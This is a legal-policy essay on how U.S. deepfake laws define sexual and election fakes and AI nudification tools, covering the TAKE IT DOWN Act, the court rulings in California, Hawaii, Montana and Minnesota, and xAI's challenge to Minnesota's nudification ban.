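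A convincing fake is harder to classify when it is labeled as fake, as on the website CFAKE. The site's landing page described its pictures of famous women as "digitally retouched and altered", and its terms declared every picture fake unless marked as real. The government still seized its two domain names in June 2026. TechSpot's *Justice Department seizes websites that published deepfake nudes of famous women* (2026) reports that this was the first domain seizure under the Act. French investigators had counted about 300,000 images on the site.

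The affidavit attached to the U.S. District Court's *Warrant by Telephone or Other Reliable Electronic Means* (2026) quotes these disclaimers and still calls the pictures digital forgeries. It does not compare them with authentic images from a reasonable person's perspective. The judge needed only probable cause to issue the warrant and had only the government's account, so the seizure is weak authority on the legal effect of labels.

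The wording favours the government when the label is on another page, because the reasonable person views the *depiction* as a whole, and a landing page isn't part of the depiction. A mark printed across the picture is more debatable. The albums that Hernandez allegedly posted are also more debatable, because ordinary photos morph into explicit ones, which shows that the explicit ones are fake. The law's purpose is a reason to ignore labels here, because labels can prevent deception, but a sexual deepfake humiliates its victim even when every viewer knows it is fake.

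An image that only experts can identify as fake is the easiest of the three cases. It counts as a forgery even if specialist software would expose it at once, because the reasonable person is not a forensic analyst. The invisible marks that the EU now requires in AI output don't change this, since an ordinary viewer can't see them.

### Does realism exclude parody?

Supporters of realism tests argue that such tests protect parody without a special exemption. Parody relies on exaggeration that the audience must notice to get the joke, and a picture that nobody could mistake for the real thing falls outside the definition. A federal judge in Minnesota reasoned similarly in January 2025. FindLaw reports that she dismissed a parody maker's challenge to the state's election deepfake law because his works were obviously parodies.

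The argument holds for caricature but not for deadpan satire, in which the picture or voice is flawless and only the content is absurd. A test based on whether viewers would believe the event took place can take that absurdity into account, but a test based on whether the image is indistinguishable from a photograph mostly can't, so better software puts a satirist at greater legal risk. Even under the more generous test, satirists have to guess whether a jury would decide that a reasonable person would get the joke, and cautious ones will publish less.

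The public concern element of the TAKE IT DOWN Act might help satirists. During a row over a mayor's budget, for example, a satirist might post a photorealistic picture of her naked, as the emperor with no clothes. The picture is intimate and realistic, she did not consent, and she could probably show reputational harm. The satirist would have to argue that the picture concerns public affairs. But the legal test is whether "what is depicted" is a matter of public concern, and a prosecutor would answer that the picture depicts her naked body. A separate exemption for satire would be safer than relying on the realism test.

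### How the test ages

Hawaii's list of techniques was already out of date when the legislature passed it, whereas the phrase "appears to be", from 1996, would still describe the output of today's generators. That phrase failed because it covered too much, not because the technology changed. A realism test also covers more output as generators improve, without the legislature having to amend the statute.

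If people come to assume that every video is fake, a test that depends on belief will cover fewer and fewer videos, even though they look as real as before. India's rules have this weakness because they depend on whether viewers would probably take the content for the real thing. The comparison in the TAKE IT DOWN Act is less vulnerable because it doesn't depend on trust. Its coverage can still shrink if the public learns to spot flaws it used to overlook, so an image that counted as a forgery one year might not the next.

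The larger problem is that realism is a proxy for deception, and sexual deepfakes do more than deceive. A crude fake that classmates share to mock a girl may harm her as much as a perfect one. Legislators could drop the realism test and rely on identity, consent and harm, but the crime would then cover sexual caricature, and the public concern clause would probably matter more in court. The Act also does not punish someone who makes a forgery but neither publishes it nor threatens to. Minnesota has tried to stop such images earlier by banning nudification technology itself, and Grok's developer, xAI, is challenging that law in court (Masnick, 2026).

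## Defining election deepfakes by intent and likely harm

Legislators have added clauses to election deepfake laws about when a person publishes the fake, what that person knows or intends, and how the fake is likely to affect the vote. These laws can't use consent to separate harmful fakes from harmless ones, as laws on sexual deepfakes can, because no candidate agrees to an attack ad and voters have good reason to see attack ads anyway. Realism isn't a sufficient test either, because a convincing fake of a governor might defraud voters, but it might also be a joke or show where her policies could lead.

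Federal courts have considered such laws from four states. California passed two of them in 2024, AB 2839 for people who distribute election fakes and AB 2655 for the large platforms that carry them.

| Law | When it applies | Required knowledge or intent | Effect on the election |
|---|---|---|---|
| California AB 2839 | From 120 days before an election | Knowing that the content is false, or reckless disregard for the truth | Reasonably likely to harm a candidate's reputation or electoral prospects, or falsely undermine confidence in the result |
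| California AB 2655 | Removal from 120 days before an election; labels from six months before | Platform knows, or recklessly ignores, that the content meets the definition | Much the same as AB 2839 |
| Hawaii Act 191 (2024) | February to the general election in even years | Reckless distribution, in reckless disregard of the effect | A risk of harming a candidate's reputation or prospects, or of changing how people vote |
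| Montana (2025) | 60 days before an election | Distributor knew or should have known it was a deepfake; an intent to injure a reputation or deceive | None beyond the intent |
| Minnesota (2023) | Originally 90 days before an election | Knowing or recklessly ignoring that it is a deepfake, with intent to injure a candidate or influence the result | None beyond the intent |

The time limits did little to help these laws in court. Hawaii's law applied for about nine months of each election year, and even Montana's 60-day window covers the weeks when political speech matters most.

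### The platform law and Section 230

AB 2655 applied to platforms with at least a million users in California. According to the *Answering Brief of Plaintiff-Appellee X Corp* (2026), a platform had to let Californians report election fakes, reply to each report within 36 hours, and remove or label any fake that met the definition within 72 hours. Candidates, officials and government lawyers could sue a platform for leaving too much up, but nobody could sue one for taking too much down, so the law gave platforms an incentive to remove too much, as the removal duty in the TAKE IT DOWN Act does.

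Both California laws used the term "materially deceptive content" for digitally made or altered audio or visual material that a reasonable person would mistake for "an authentic record" of what it depicts. To apply AB 2655, a platform also had to know who was a candidate and what that candidate had actually said and done. The trial court counted at least 866 candidates in the 2026 election cycle.

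X Corp., which owns the social network X, offers some hard cases. In 2023 the Republican National Committee published a video of AI-generated scenes from an imagined second Biden term, with financial collapse and rising crime. California's legislators cited it as an example of AI misinformation, though it probably doesn't portray Biden doing or saying anything. In 2024 an account supporting Kamala Harris posted a five-second clip of JD Vance saying that the charge of being anti-union is sometimes true of Republicans. The clip ended just before Vance added "but not me and not Donald Trump".

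X Corp. has a strong interest in making the law look unworkable, but the Vance clip does show a gap in it. All the words in the clip are real, so it is arguably an authentic record of those five seconds. It could still mislead more voters than an AI-generated picture of a ruined city.

Judge John Mendez decided the case on other grounds, ruling in August 2025 that Section 230 of the federal Communications Decency Act of 1996 displaced all of AB 2655. Section 230 provides that no online service "shall be treated as the publisher or speaker" of content that somebody else supplies, and it overrides inconsistent state laws. The Daily Journal's *Federal judge strikes down California deepfake law* (2025) quotes Mendez's remark from the bench that no part of AB 2655 could "be salvaged".

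The *Order and Final Judgment and Permanent Injunction as to AB 2655* (US District Court for the Eastern District of California, 2025) bars the state from enforcing the law against X Corp. and the video platform Rumble. It leaves their other claims, including free speech, undecided. The law's defect was whom it made liable, so a better definition would not have prevented the injunction.

California has appealed to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states. The state argues that AB 2655 does not treat platforms as publishers because it leaves them no editorial discretion, requiring them to remove or label any reported fake that meets the definition. X Corp. replies that Section 230 exists to stop governments from taking that discretion away, and that deciding whether a clip is satire or likely to hurt a candidate requires considerable discretion. The appeal appears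 to be undecided. A win for California would revive the law, but the courts would still have to resolve the free speech claims.

### Laws that punish only the unflattering fake

Christopher Kohls, who posts political videos as "Mr Reagan", and the satirical website The Babylon Bee were among those who challenged AB 2839 on free speech grounds. Kohls had made a mock campaign advertisement in which an AI imitation of Kamala Harris's voice calls her a "diversity hire" and a puppet of the deep state. Elon Musk reposted it, and California's governor, Gavin Newsom, said it should be illegal.

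The law covered materially deceptive content that showed a candidate doing or saying something they had not done or said, if the content was "reasonably likely" to harm the candidate's reputation or electoral prospects. Separate clauses covered fakes of election officials, ballots and voting machines that were likely to undermine confidence in an election result. Anyone who received such content could sue for damages, even if the defendant had only passed it on.

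The US District Court for the Eastern District of California held in its *Order Granting Plaintiffs' Motion for Summary Judgment* (2025) that the harm clause made the law discriminate by viewpoint. A fake of a candidate kicking a dog could break the law, while an equally false one of her rescuing a child from a river could not. Judge Mendez therefore rejected California's request to weigh the law's constitutional applications against its unconstitutional ones under *Moody v. NetChoice*. In his view, a law that discriminates by viewpoint has the same flaw in every application.

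Montana's law faced the same objection in September 2026. Dan Bartel, a former state legislator, runs a group that had mailed voters doctored pictures of politicians holding pride flags and wearing pronoun badges. Several of its targets filed complaints under the state's 2025 deepfake law, which exempts satire and otherwise requires a disclaimer, and Bartel sued. Ibrahim (2026), in *Montana's anti-deepfakes law just hit a First Amendment roadblock*, reports that Judge Susan Watters temporarily barred the state from enforcing the law because the challengers were likely to win on free speech grounds.

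Ibrahim links that ruling to a clause limiting the law to synthetic media made "with the intent to injure the reputation" of a candidate or party. Bartel's lawyers had attacked the same feature in the Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute's *Reply Brief in Support of Plaintiffs’ Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2026), complaining that the law permits AI content that boosts a candidate and that Montana had not defended this difference in treatment. The state may have had a defence. In a complaint against Bartel, one legislator alleged an intent to injure her reputation "or otherwise deceive a voter", and if those last words come from the statute, they could also cover a flattering fake.

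Hawaii's Act 191 was more even-handed. It covered media that risked harming a candidate, but also media that risked "changing the voting behavior of voters", which a flattering fake can do as easily as a damaging one. The U.S. District Court for the District of Hawaii accepted that this wording did not discriminate by viewpoint on its face, but still expected one-sided enforcement because no candidate would sue over a fake that had won votes for her.

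Making the law even-handed also made it much broader. A clause that protects candidates only from attack discriminates by viewpoint, but extending it to content that sways voters in any direction makes it cover all campaigning. Fixing the viewpoint problem this way worsens overbreadth and vagueness.

### Recklessness about persuading voters

Act 191 made it a crime to recklessly distribute materially deceptive media "in reckless disregard of the risk" of those effects. A first offence was a petty misdemeanour, and a second within five years was a misdemeanour. If the person intended to cause violence or bodily harm, the offence was a felony. Hawaii argued that these mental-state requirements adequately limited the law's scope.

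A recklessness requirement usually narrows a law. A public official who sues for defamation in the United States must prove that the speaker knew a statement was false or recklessly ignored whether it was true, so an honest mistake is not enough. Hawaii instead applied recklessness to the risk that a message would harm a candidate's electoral prospects. This does little to narrow the law, because campaign advertisements are meant to hurt an opponent's chances and almost everyone who publishes one knows that it may do so.

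Dawn O'Brien, who challenged the Act with The Babylon Bee, wanted to post AI-generated images of Governor Josh Green holding signs with slogans such as "Free speech is cancelled". She readily declared that she intended to persuade people not to vote for him or was reckless about doing so, which meant she met the element that should have protected innocent speakers.

In *United States v. Hansen*, an intent requirement saved an immigration statute because the intent had to concern an unlawful act. Persuading people to vote against a governor, by contrast, is lawful, so proving that someone intended to do it doesn't separate the guilty from the innocent. Only the picture's falsity could do that, but a test based on falsity would also cover most satire.

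Hawaii's court also found the clause vague. Speakers had to estimate the political risk before posting, and officials then had to estimate it themselves, with only their own judgement to guide them. Mendez had reached a similar conclusion about California's phrase "reasonably likely". His example is a satirical video of a candidate calling for open borders. It might delight her supporters and repel everyone else, so whether it harms her prospects depends on who sees it. When he asked California's lawyer whether AB 2839 covered the Harris parody that had started the lawsuit, the lawyer took no position.

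These findings are more persuasive for electoral prospects than for reputation. Juries have decided for centuries whether a statement tends to damage someone's reputation, but they have no comparable experience of predicting votes. Montana's satire exemption was not much easier to apply. The state's regulator dismissed the complaints against Bartel because the mailers were "humorous or outlandish" enough to qualify, but only on 20 August, the day before the court hearing and months after the mailers went out in the spring. A speaker gets little benefit from an exemption when the decision comes that late.

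The overbreadth finding in Hawaii follows from the same clauses. The Act applied to any communication that supported or opposed a candidate, even if it identified the candidate only "by implication". The court concluded that the satire and commentary covered by the Act would consistently outweigh the defamatory and fraudulent material that the state could lawfully punish.

### Actual harm and the risk of harm

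Both states tried to present their laws as modern versions of defamation and fraud laws, which target false speech that the First Amendment does not protect. They needed to fit an existing exception because the Supreme Court has refused to create a general one for false speech. In *United States v. Alvarez* (2012), it struck down a federal ban on falsely claiming to have received military medals, even though the defendant knew his claim was false.

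Judges in both California and Hawaii found that the resemblance failed on harm.

| | Harm the claimant must normally show | Who may bring the case |
|---|---|---|
| Defamation | Damage to the claimant's own reputation | The person defamed |
| Fraud | Somebody relied on the lie and lost by it | The person deceived, or a prosecutor |
| AB 2839 | The fake was reasonably likely to hurt a candidate or undermine confidence | Any recipient; the government for an injunction |
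| Act 191 | The distributor recklessly ignored a risk of harm or of changed votes | Officials, the person depicted, candidates likely to suffer injury, groups representing voters likely to be deceived |

If someone posts a fake recording of a mayor admitting to taking a bribe, the mayor can sue for defamation, but she has to prove that the recording is false, that the person who posted it knew this or recklessly disregarded it, and that it damaged her reputation. Under AB 2839, a stranger who came across the recording could have sued before anybody believed it, based on a prediction about the election. Mendez considered this "almost boundless" group of potential plaintiffs the law's most significant departure from the older categories, because it invited political opponents to use lawsuits as a weapon.

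The line between actual harm and risk is less clear than the two opinions suggest. American defamation law sometimes lets a jury presume damage without proof. Both opinions also treat laws against lying about voting procedures as an acceptable alternative, and such laws can apply before any harm occurs. Hawaii already bans knowingly publishing false information about the time, date, place or means of voting, and the court's description of that offence includes no requirement that anyone miss the vote.

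Anyone can check a claim about the date of an election, and a voter who believes a false one loses her vote as a direct result. A fake confession is harder to check, and its effect on an election depends on how thousands of people interpret it. Courts seem ready to accept a law aimed at future harm when the falsehood is as easy to check as an election date and leads as directly to harm.

Mendez suggested narrower laws along these lines. California could limit liability to false speech that actually causes interference with voters, coercion or intimidation. It could cover only demonstrably false statements about matters such as when and where to vote, or let only candidates who have suffered actual harm sue. He did not rule that any of these would be constitutional, but they are the clearest drafting advice a court has yet given on election deepfakes.

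They would also leave a great deal uncovered. The mayor in the example might win damages a year after losing office.

### Whether corrections can keep up

The states' best argument starts from that delay. Neither court doubted that protecting elections is a compelling interest. Before New Hampshire's 2024 primary, voters received automated calls in which a clone of President Biden's voice urged them to stay home. The states presented research suggesting that political deepfakes can confuse people, discourage them from voting and lower their trust in real news.

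Strict scrutiny also required the states to show that no less restrictive measure would work. Both submitted expert evidence that political deepfakes are "sticky", meaning that their effect persists, and that they spread too quickly for anyone to counteract. If that is right, the traditional American remedy of counter-speech, which answers false speech with true speech, comes too late.

The challengers' expert in Hawaii replied that written falsehoods can also be convincing, persistent and quick to spread, so nothing about deepfakes justifies a special ban. The expert also cited studies in which fact-checking by large numbers of users reduced the spread of misinformation. In California, the challengers said Community Notes, which lets X users attach corrections to posts, already works at scale.

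The two sides in the Hawaii case nearly agreed on public education. The state's expert accepted that people with better media skills are more likely to spot political deepfakes, and objected mainly that teaching those skills would take more resources than a ban. In response, the U.S. District Court for the District of Hawaii cited Supreme Court precedent that a state may not "sacrifice speech for efficiency".

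Much of this depended on what the state had to prove. Hawaii conceded that less restrictive alternatives existed and claimed only that they were less effective. There was no sign that its legislature had considered them, and its lawyers produced no evidence that existing laws on defamation and election fraud were inadequate. A state that had considered the alternatives and gathered such evidence might do better, though both opinions set a demanding standard.

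The courts' faith in counter-speech is least convincing for a fake that appears on the last evening of a campaign. Even if corrections generally work, one that needs a day to circulate will come too late if the polls close in twelve hours. Neither court had to consider a law limited to the final days of a campaign, because California's law applied from four months before the election and Hawaii's from February.

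The New Hampshire calls are ambiguous evidence on whether older laws are enough. The Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute points out that the state charged the political consultant behind them with felony voter suppression, an existing offence unrelated to deepfakes. But a jury acquitted him in June 2025. The federal communications regulator had more success, imposing a $6 million fine under rules against faking a caller's number, which apply whatever the caller says.

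### Compulsory labels on parody

California and Hawaii both argued that satirists could easily comply by adding a disclaimer, which would take their work outside the prohibition. California's AB 2839 allowed satire and parody if they carried a notice that the media had been manipulated for that purpose. Hawaii's Act 191 required the disclaimer's text to be at least as large as any other text in the video and visible throughout. If the maker had altered existing material, the disclaimer also had to direct viewers to the original.

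California first argued that the law didn't cover parody, because no reasonable person would take it for an authentic record. That was hard to reconcile with its earlier statement that a voter could have believed the Harris parody was real. The Babylon Bee's headlines have also fooled readers and attracted fact-checkers. A satirist who could not be sure that everyone would recognize the parody had to add the label or risk a lawsuit.

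The US District Court for the Eastern District of California held that such a label is compelled speech, subject to strict scrutiny even when its words are true. California's notice would have filled the whole screen on many videos. Judge Mendez wrote that shrinking it would not have solved the problem, because "a mandatory disclaimer for parody or satire would kill the joke". Hawaii's court quoted that line with approval.

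States, including Montana, have often compared these labels to the "paid for by" notices on campaign advertisements, which the Supreme Court has upheld. The Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute answers that a sponsor's name identifies the speaker and helps voters trace the funding, whereas a deepfake label comments on the message itself. One of Bartel's mailers accused a state senator of voting to raise the gas tax. The disclaimer would have had to say that the mailer showed conduct that "falsely appears to be authentic or truthful", and a reader could easily take that as a retraction of the tax claim.

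That example is stronger than the complaint about spoiled jokes, because it applies to serious political argument too. A more precise notice, such as "this picture is AI-generated", would largely avoid the confusion, but it would still be compelled political speech and would have to pass strict scrutiny under both courts' approach.

California also asked Mendez to strike out only the rule on text size and keep the rest of the parody exemption. He declined, partly because comedians would then have had to label their work, while the label rule would not have covered fakes made in earnest to deceive. He described the defect as singling out certain speakers instead of requiring labels on deceptive content generally. Montana's disclaimer rule was closer to a general labelling requirement, but a court has blocked it for now.

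### Minnesota's law remains in force

Minnesota's 2023 statute makes it a crime to disseminate a deepfake close to an election without the consent of the person depicted. The defendant must know or recklessly ignore that it is a deepfake, and must intend to injure a candidate or influence the result. The consent element adds little, as in any election law. "Influence the result" covers flattering fakes, which should help against a charge of viewpoint discrimination, but everyone who campaigns intends to influence the result.

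Kohls and Mary Franson, a Republican state legislator who had shared his work, also challenged this law. In February 2026 the Eighth Circuit upheld a lower court's refusal to block it while their lawsuit continued. Bloomberg Law's *Minnesota Political Deepfake Ban to Stay in Place During Lawsuit* (2026) reports that Franson had waited 16 months after the law passed before asking for an injunction, which undercut her claim that the matter was urgent.

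The judges also held that Kohls could not sue because he labelled his videos as parody and so fell outside the statute, according to the Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute. They held that Franson could sue, although nobody had filed a complaint against her. Voluntarily labelling a video as parody can therefore protect a satirist under Minnesota's law, but it may also prevent him from challenging that law.

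The Eighth Circuit did not decide whether Minnesota's law is constitutional. X Corp. challenged the law in a separate case in April 2025, arguing that it violates the First Amendment, is too vague and conflicts with Section 230. The Section 230 argument resembles the one that defeated AB 2655, although Minnesota's statute applies to anyone who disseminates a deepfake and was not written specifically for platforms.

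In August 2026 the Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute knew of only two rulings on whether a state may prohibit political deepfakes, from California and Hawaii, and both went against the state. The institute was arguing for one side, but its count suggests that no court had yet upheld such a law on the merits, or ruled against Minnesota's on the merits. Montana's preliminary ruling followed a month later.

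All three rulings come from trial courts within the Ninth Circuit, and other judges are free to disagree with them. Hawaii's attorney general and the other state defendants may not enforce Act 191 at all, while the order on AB 2839 protects only the people and companies that sued.

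## Defining the tool instead of the image

Most deepfake laws apply to the people who publish a fake or the platforms that carry it. In 2026 Minnesota tried to act earlier by banning the software that makes sexual fakes. Its nudification ban, often called by its bill number, HF 1606, took effect on 1 August and was the first such state law in the United States. A service's liability depends on what it lets users do, whether or not anyone publishes the result.

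### How Minnesota defined "nudify"

The Minnesota Legislature's *Chapter 72--H.F.No. 1606* defines nudifying as altering or generating an image or video so that it shows an intimate part of an identifiable individual that "an original unaltered image or video" did not show. The result must also be so realistic that a reasonable person would believe the intimate part belongs to that individual.

Anyone who owns or controls a website, app, program or other service must not let a user access, download or use it to nudify an image, and must not nudify one on a user's behalf. Nobody may advertise such a service. The state's attorney general can seek a civil penalty of up to $500,000 for each unlawful access, download or use. The person depicted can sue for up to three times their actual damages, plus punitive damages.

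The Act has no knowledge or consent element. A company is liable even if it forbade the picture, tried to block it and never learned that a user had made it. It is also liable if the user was the person in the picture. A separate bill from May 2026, the Minnesota Legislature's *SF 5271* (2026), proposed to make it a crime to nudify an image of another person, which would have made the user liable.

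The definition broadened as the bill progressed. *Minnesota House Bill HF1606* (2025), as filed in February 2025, covered only images altered "to reveal" an intimate part. A month later, the Senate's companion bill, *SF1119* (2025), covered images "altered or generated to depict" one, and the final law kept that wording. The change was sensible, because an AI tool generates a new body rather than revealing the one under the clothes.

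But the final text still compares the output with "an original" image. If a user types a singer's name and uploads nothing, it's unclear which image is the original. A court would probably accept any ordinary photograph of her as the original, but the drafters could have removed the doubt in a few words.

### A definition borrowed from the assault laws

Legislators often save effort by borrowing a definition from another statute. The first version of HF 1606 took its definition of "intimate part" from the state's civil law on sexual deepfakes, where the term broadly means the genitals, pubic area, anus and female nipples. The final version took its definition from the criminal code on sexual assault, where intimate parts include the genital area and the "groin, inner thigh, buttocks, or breast of a human being," according to the Minnesota Legislature's *2025 Minnesota Statutes* (2025).

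The list makes sense in its original place, where it helps define criminal touching. Grabbing a stranger's inner thigh can be a sexual assault whatever the victim's sex or clothing. But when the list is applied to images, "inner thigh" could cover a photo of a runner in shorts, and "breast of a human being" could include a man's bare chest.

xAI, which makes the chatbot Grok and its image generator, Grok Imagine, sued in July 2026 and made much of this. News From The States describes one of the company's examples, an AI-generated image that President Trump had posted of himself, the vice president and several cabinet members in swimwear in the Lincoln Memorial Reflecting Pool. xAI argued that the men's bare chests could bring the picture within the ban.

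The Minnesota Attorney General's Office replied in its *Memorandum of Law in Opposition to X.AI’s Motion for a Preliminary Injunction* (2026) that the law concerns exposure that a person did not choose, not nudity as such. A competitive swimmer chooses to appear in a Speedo, but software that edits a photo of a fully dressed person to show him in one takes that choice away.

This is a reasonable case for covering swimwear. Grok's bikini pictures of real people had caused an outcry months before, and the TAKE IT DOWN Act's definition excludes most pictures of that kind. But the argument doesn't resolve the problem with the politicians, who had also been dressed. Minnesota insisted that xAI was wrong about the Reflecting Pool image, but it also advised anyone who wanted a satirical picture of a shirtless politician to use Photoshop instead, which would be unnecessary if the AI version were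 lawful.

As a fallback, the state asked the federal court to refer the meaning of "intimate part" to the Minnesota Supreme Court. A narrower reading might save the law, but companies have to decide what to block before they know which reading applies. A list written for pictures could have expressly named underwear and swimwear and left out men's chests.

### The exemption for human skill

HF 1606 exempts a service that "requires the technical skill of a user to nudify". The Act defines technical skill as a human creator's substantial use of individual technological or artistic skill and judgement in controlling the output. Someone can therefore still paint a nude body onto a photograph by hand in an editing program, and the maker can still offer the program.

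The exemption is an unusual technique clause because it separates tools by how much effort they take to use, not by whether they use AI, so it shouldn't become outdated when a new kind of model arrives. It also reflects how AI tools have made fakes easier to produce. One witness told legislators that a 12-year-old could photograph a classmate and make a pornographic fake "in the time it takes to walk between classes". Faking such a picture by hand takes practice, which limits how many people can do it.

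Minnesota went further and argued that a picture made in Photoshop would be easier to identify as fake. That is doubtful if the editor is skilled, and the person depicted suffers the same injury either way.

Editing programs now combine manual brushes with AI features that fill in a selected area on request. If the AI feature will produce a nude body from a short instruction, the program does not require technical skill to nudify, even though most of its users are skilled. The exemption for tools that require such skill may also cover services it was not meant for. Suppose Grok's filters were so good that only an expert could get a nude image past them, after hours of devising misleading instructions. xAI could argue that its service requires technical skill to nudify. That defence would fail once the expert posted the instructions online for others to copy, so the same software could gain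 or lose the exemption without any change to its code.

### Whether a function is content

The state's main constitutional argument is that HF 1606 regulates a product feature, not speech. On that view, the law would face intermediate scrutiny at most.

The Minnesota Attorney General's Office relied heavily on *Green v. Department of Justice* (2024), in which a federal appeals court considered the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, a 1998 law that bans trafficking in tools for breaking digital locks on copyrighted works. The judges compared selling such tools to selling lock picks for breaking into bookstores, which is not expression even though the burglar may want to read the books. Minnesota added that xAI doesn't speak when Grok makes a picture, because by the company's own account its users create the images.

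xAI contends that the law is based on content because it applies or not according to what a picture shows. As a reading of the definition, that seems right. A court can establish that a tool breaks the lock on a film without watching the film. To establish that a tool nudifies, it has to look at the output and decide whether the picture realistically shows an intimate part of an identifiable person. If relabelling this as a function were enough, a legislature could ban the function of drawing the governor as a clown.

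Minnesota would answer that a ban on clown pictures suppresses an idea, while HF 1606 treats a nudified politician and a nudified pop star alike. This answers the objection about viewpoint discrimination but not the one about discrimination by subject. The state also cited *City of Austin v. Reagan National Advertising* (2022), in which the Supreme Court treated a billboard rule as neutral although officials had to read a sign to apply it. But those officials read the sign only to learn whether it advertised something located elsewhere, whereas HF 1606 imposes its ban because of what the picture shows.

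Minnesota could still win the case if it lost this argument. Obscenity and sexual abuse images of real children have no constitutional protection, and xAI's overbreadth challenge has to take into account the law's application to that material. The state pointed out that xAI gave figures for the illegal material it had reported but not for the lawful pictures it feared losing.

Minnesota had a weaker argument when it cited its own supreme court's decision in *State v. Casillas* (2020) to claim that nonconsensual sexual images are also unprotected. The court upheld the state's law on leaked intimate images under strict scrutiny, without placing such images outside the First Amendment. Lack of consent was an element of the offence.

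### Consent, safeguards and harm at creation

*xAI sues Minnesota over law banning AI ‘nudification’ tech* (Levy and Ortutay, 2026) reports xAI's objection that the ban covers pictures even when the person depicted agreed to them or made them. xAI did not dispute the state's interest in stopping people from distributing fake nudes without consent.

Minnesota replied that consenting adults don't need the software, because a woman who wants a nude picture of herself can take one. The court in *Green* had reasoned similarly that a teacher who wanted to show a class part of a film could use a DVD player with a fast-forward button. This reasoning works for a couple at home, but not for an actress who licenses an AI double so that she does not have to undress on set.

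A practical reason to leave consent out of the definition is that a tool can't verify it, and a user ticking a box doesn't prove that the person pictured agreed. RAINN, an organisation that campaigns against sexual violence, told legislators that one study found fewer than half of nudification apps asked about consent. A law could still make consent a defence and require the company to prove it, which would protect the actress but do little for an anonymous app.

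The dispute over when the harm happens matters more, because it determines whether the state may regulate the creation of images at all. xAI proposed relying on existing laws against distribution. Minnesota likened those laws to setting out buckets in a flooding room without fixing the leak. It argued that the injury to a person's dignity occurs when the software makes the image, and that the image has by then already reached one viewer, the user who requested it.

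The legislature had heard from three women targeted by a man who had also targeted dozens of others. One of the three, Jessica Guistolise, had known him for more than 20 years. She testified that at restaurants she looks around and wonders who knows about the images. Her testimony shows why a remedy that applies only after publication can be inadequate, because she cannot find out where the images went. According to RAINN, more than half of victims don't know who made the images of them. Guistolise's testimony doesn't quite prove that creation alone is the injury, since much of her fear is about who may have seen them.

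xAI's remaining objection was to strict liability. The company said its terms of service prohibit nudification and that it had suspended more than 50,000 accounts and made over 70,000 reports to the US clearing house for child exploitation material, which led to 244 arrests. Minnesota used the same figures against it. In the state's view they proved that xAI could identify illegal use and had not stopped it.

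An example with invented numbers shows the effect of having no safe harbour. Suppose a general image service handles 10 million edits a day, of which 1,000 are attempts to undress someone, and its filter stops 99% of those attempts. Ten get through, and the company faces penalties of up to $5 million for the day. A stricter filter might stop nearly all of the ten but also wrongly refuse 1% of ordinary edits, or about 100,000 edits to holiday snaps, medical pictures, fashion designs and the like. The law penalises the company for each undressing attempt that gets through but not for refusing ordinary edits.

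Safeguards would still reduce the penalties. An app with no filter would let all 1,000 attempts through and face up to $500 million. Because $500,000 is a maximum, a judge could presumably set a lower figure for a careful company, but the company can't know that figure in advance. In *Smith v. California* (1959), the US Supreme Court struck down an ordinance that made booksellers liable for obscene books even if they didn't know what the books contained, because booksellers would then stock only books they had inspected. An image service that is liable for every output has a similar reason to withdraw features, and eWeek's *Minnesota’s AI ‘Nudification’ Law Already Changed Grok* reports that xAI changed its product in the state.

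### Rulings on delay, and an appeal

No court has yet ruled on any of these arguments. On 31 July 2026 Judge Donovan Frank refused to block the law, which took effect the next day. The U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order* (2026) explains that xAI filed its motion nearly three months after the governor signed the law and only three days before it took effect, and that this delay suggested the harm was not immediate.

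Frank again refused to block Minnesota's ban on 4 September, this time after a hearing. The Minnesota Attorney General's Office's *Judge again denies X.AI’s attempt to block Minnesota’s AI nudification ban* (2026) quotes the judge as writing that xAI would have acted more quickly if it had truly feared irreparable harm. Frank also found that the balance of harms and the public interest favoured the state "steeply". MPR News' *Judge lets Minnesota enforce anti-nudification app law over xAI objection* (2026) reports that the judge said only that the constitutional issues "are complex" and that the court would examine them fully later.

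By then the US Justice Department had filed in support of xAI's challenge, Constantin (2026) reported in August in *DOJ backs xAI in fight over Minnesota nudify ban*.

xAI appealed, and Miller (2026), in *xAI loses bid to freeze Minnesota AI ‘nudify’ law during appeal*, reports that Frank also declined to suspend the law while the appeal continued. The Eighth Circuit took a different view. MPR News' *U.S. appeals court blocks Minnesota law barring 'nudified' photos in XAI lawsuit* (2026) recounts that on 2 October the appeals court put the law on hold. It did so in one sentence and gave no reasons, according to Bot Mutiny's *Appeals Court Pauses Minnesota's AI Nudification Ban as xAI Appeals* (2026).

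Courts normally consider a challenger's chance of success before granting such a request, so the order is a mildly bad sign for Minnesota. But the order is a single sentence with no explanation, so drafters can't learn from it which clause troubled the judges. The appeal was still under review in early November, when *Musk’s Minnesota Deepfake Fight Could Define AI’s First Amendment* (Kosseff, 2026) suggested that it might settle what state of mind AI companies must have before a state can hold them liable.

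### Older formulas for dual-use tools

Legislators and judges have long had to deal with products that have both good and bad uses. The formulas they have tried give very different results for three imaginary products:

- a general image service that can edit almost anything and has a good but imperfect filter against nudity
- an "undress" app that does nothing else
- an open-weight image model, which users can retrain on their own computers

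The broadest wording bans any tool *capable of* the bad use. All three products can nudify, but so can a manual photo editor. In *Sony v. Universal* (1984), by contrast, the US Supreme Court relied on capability to protect a manufacturer. Film studios had sued Sony because viewers could copy films with its home video recorder. The Court held that selling the recorder did not make Sony liable for its customers' copying, because the recorder was "capable of substantial noninfringing uses", such as recording a programme to watch later.

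A *Sony* rule for image tools would protect the general service and the open-weight model. It might also protect the undress app if its owner added a feature for restoring old photographs.

The DMCA's formula is harder to evade. It covers a tool that meets any one of three tests: it is primarily designed or produced to break digital locks, it has only limited commercially significant uses apart from that, or it is marketed for that purpose. Adding the token button would not exempt a tool under the second test, because a feature that hardly anyone uses is not commercially significant.

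Applied to nudification, the three tests would clearly cover the undress app and would normally leave out the general service. However, the result of a test based on actual use can change quickly. Testimony before Minnesota's legislature cited an estimate that about 65% of the images a new editing tool on a social media site created in its first 11 days, or roughly 3 million pictures, were photorealistic and sexualised. The state attributes the 3 million to Grok. These figures show that a general tool's main use can depend on what its users are doing in a given month, but they don't show that Grok would have met the second test, because "sexualised" is a wider category than "nudified".

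A definition based on marketing makes it easy to prove a case against an app that advertises with the slogan "Undress Any Girl You Want", an example that RAINN gave the legislature. A more discreet seller can make proof harder by relying on word of mouth.

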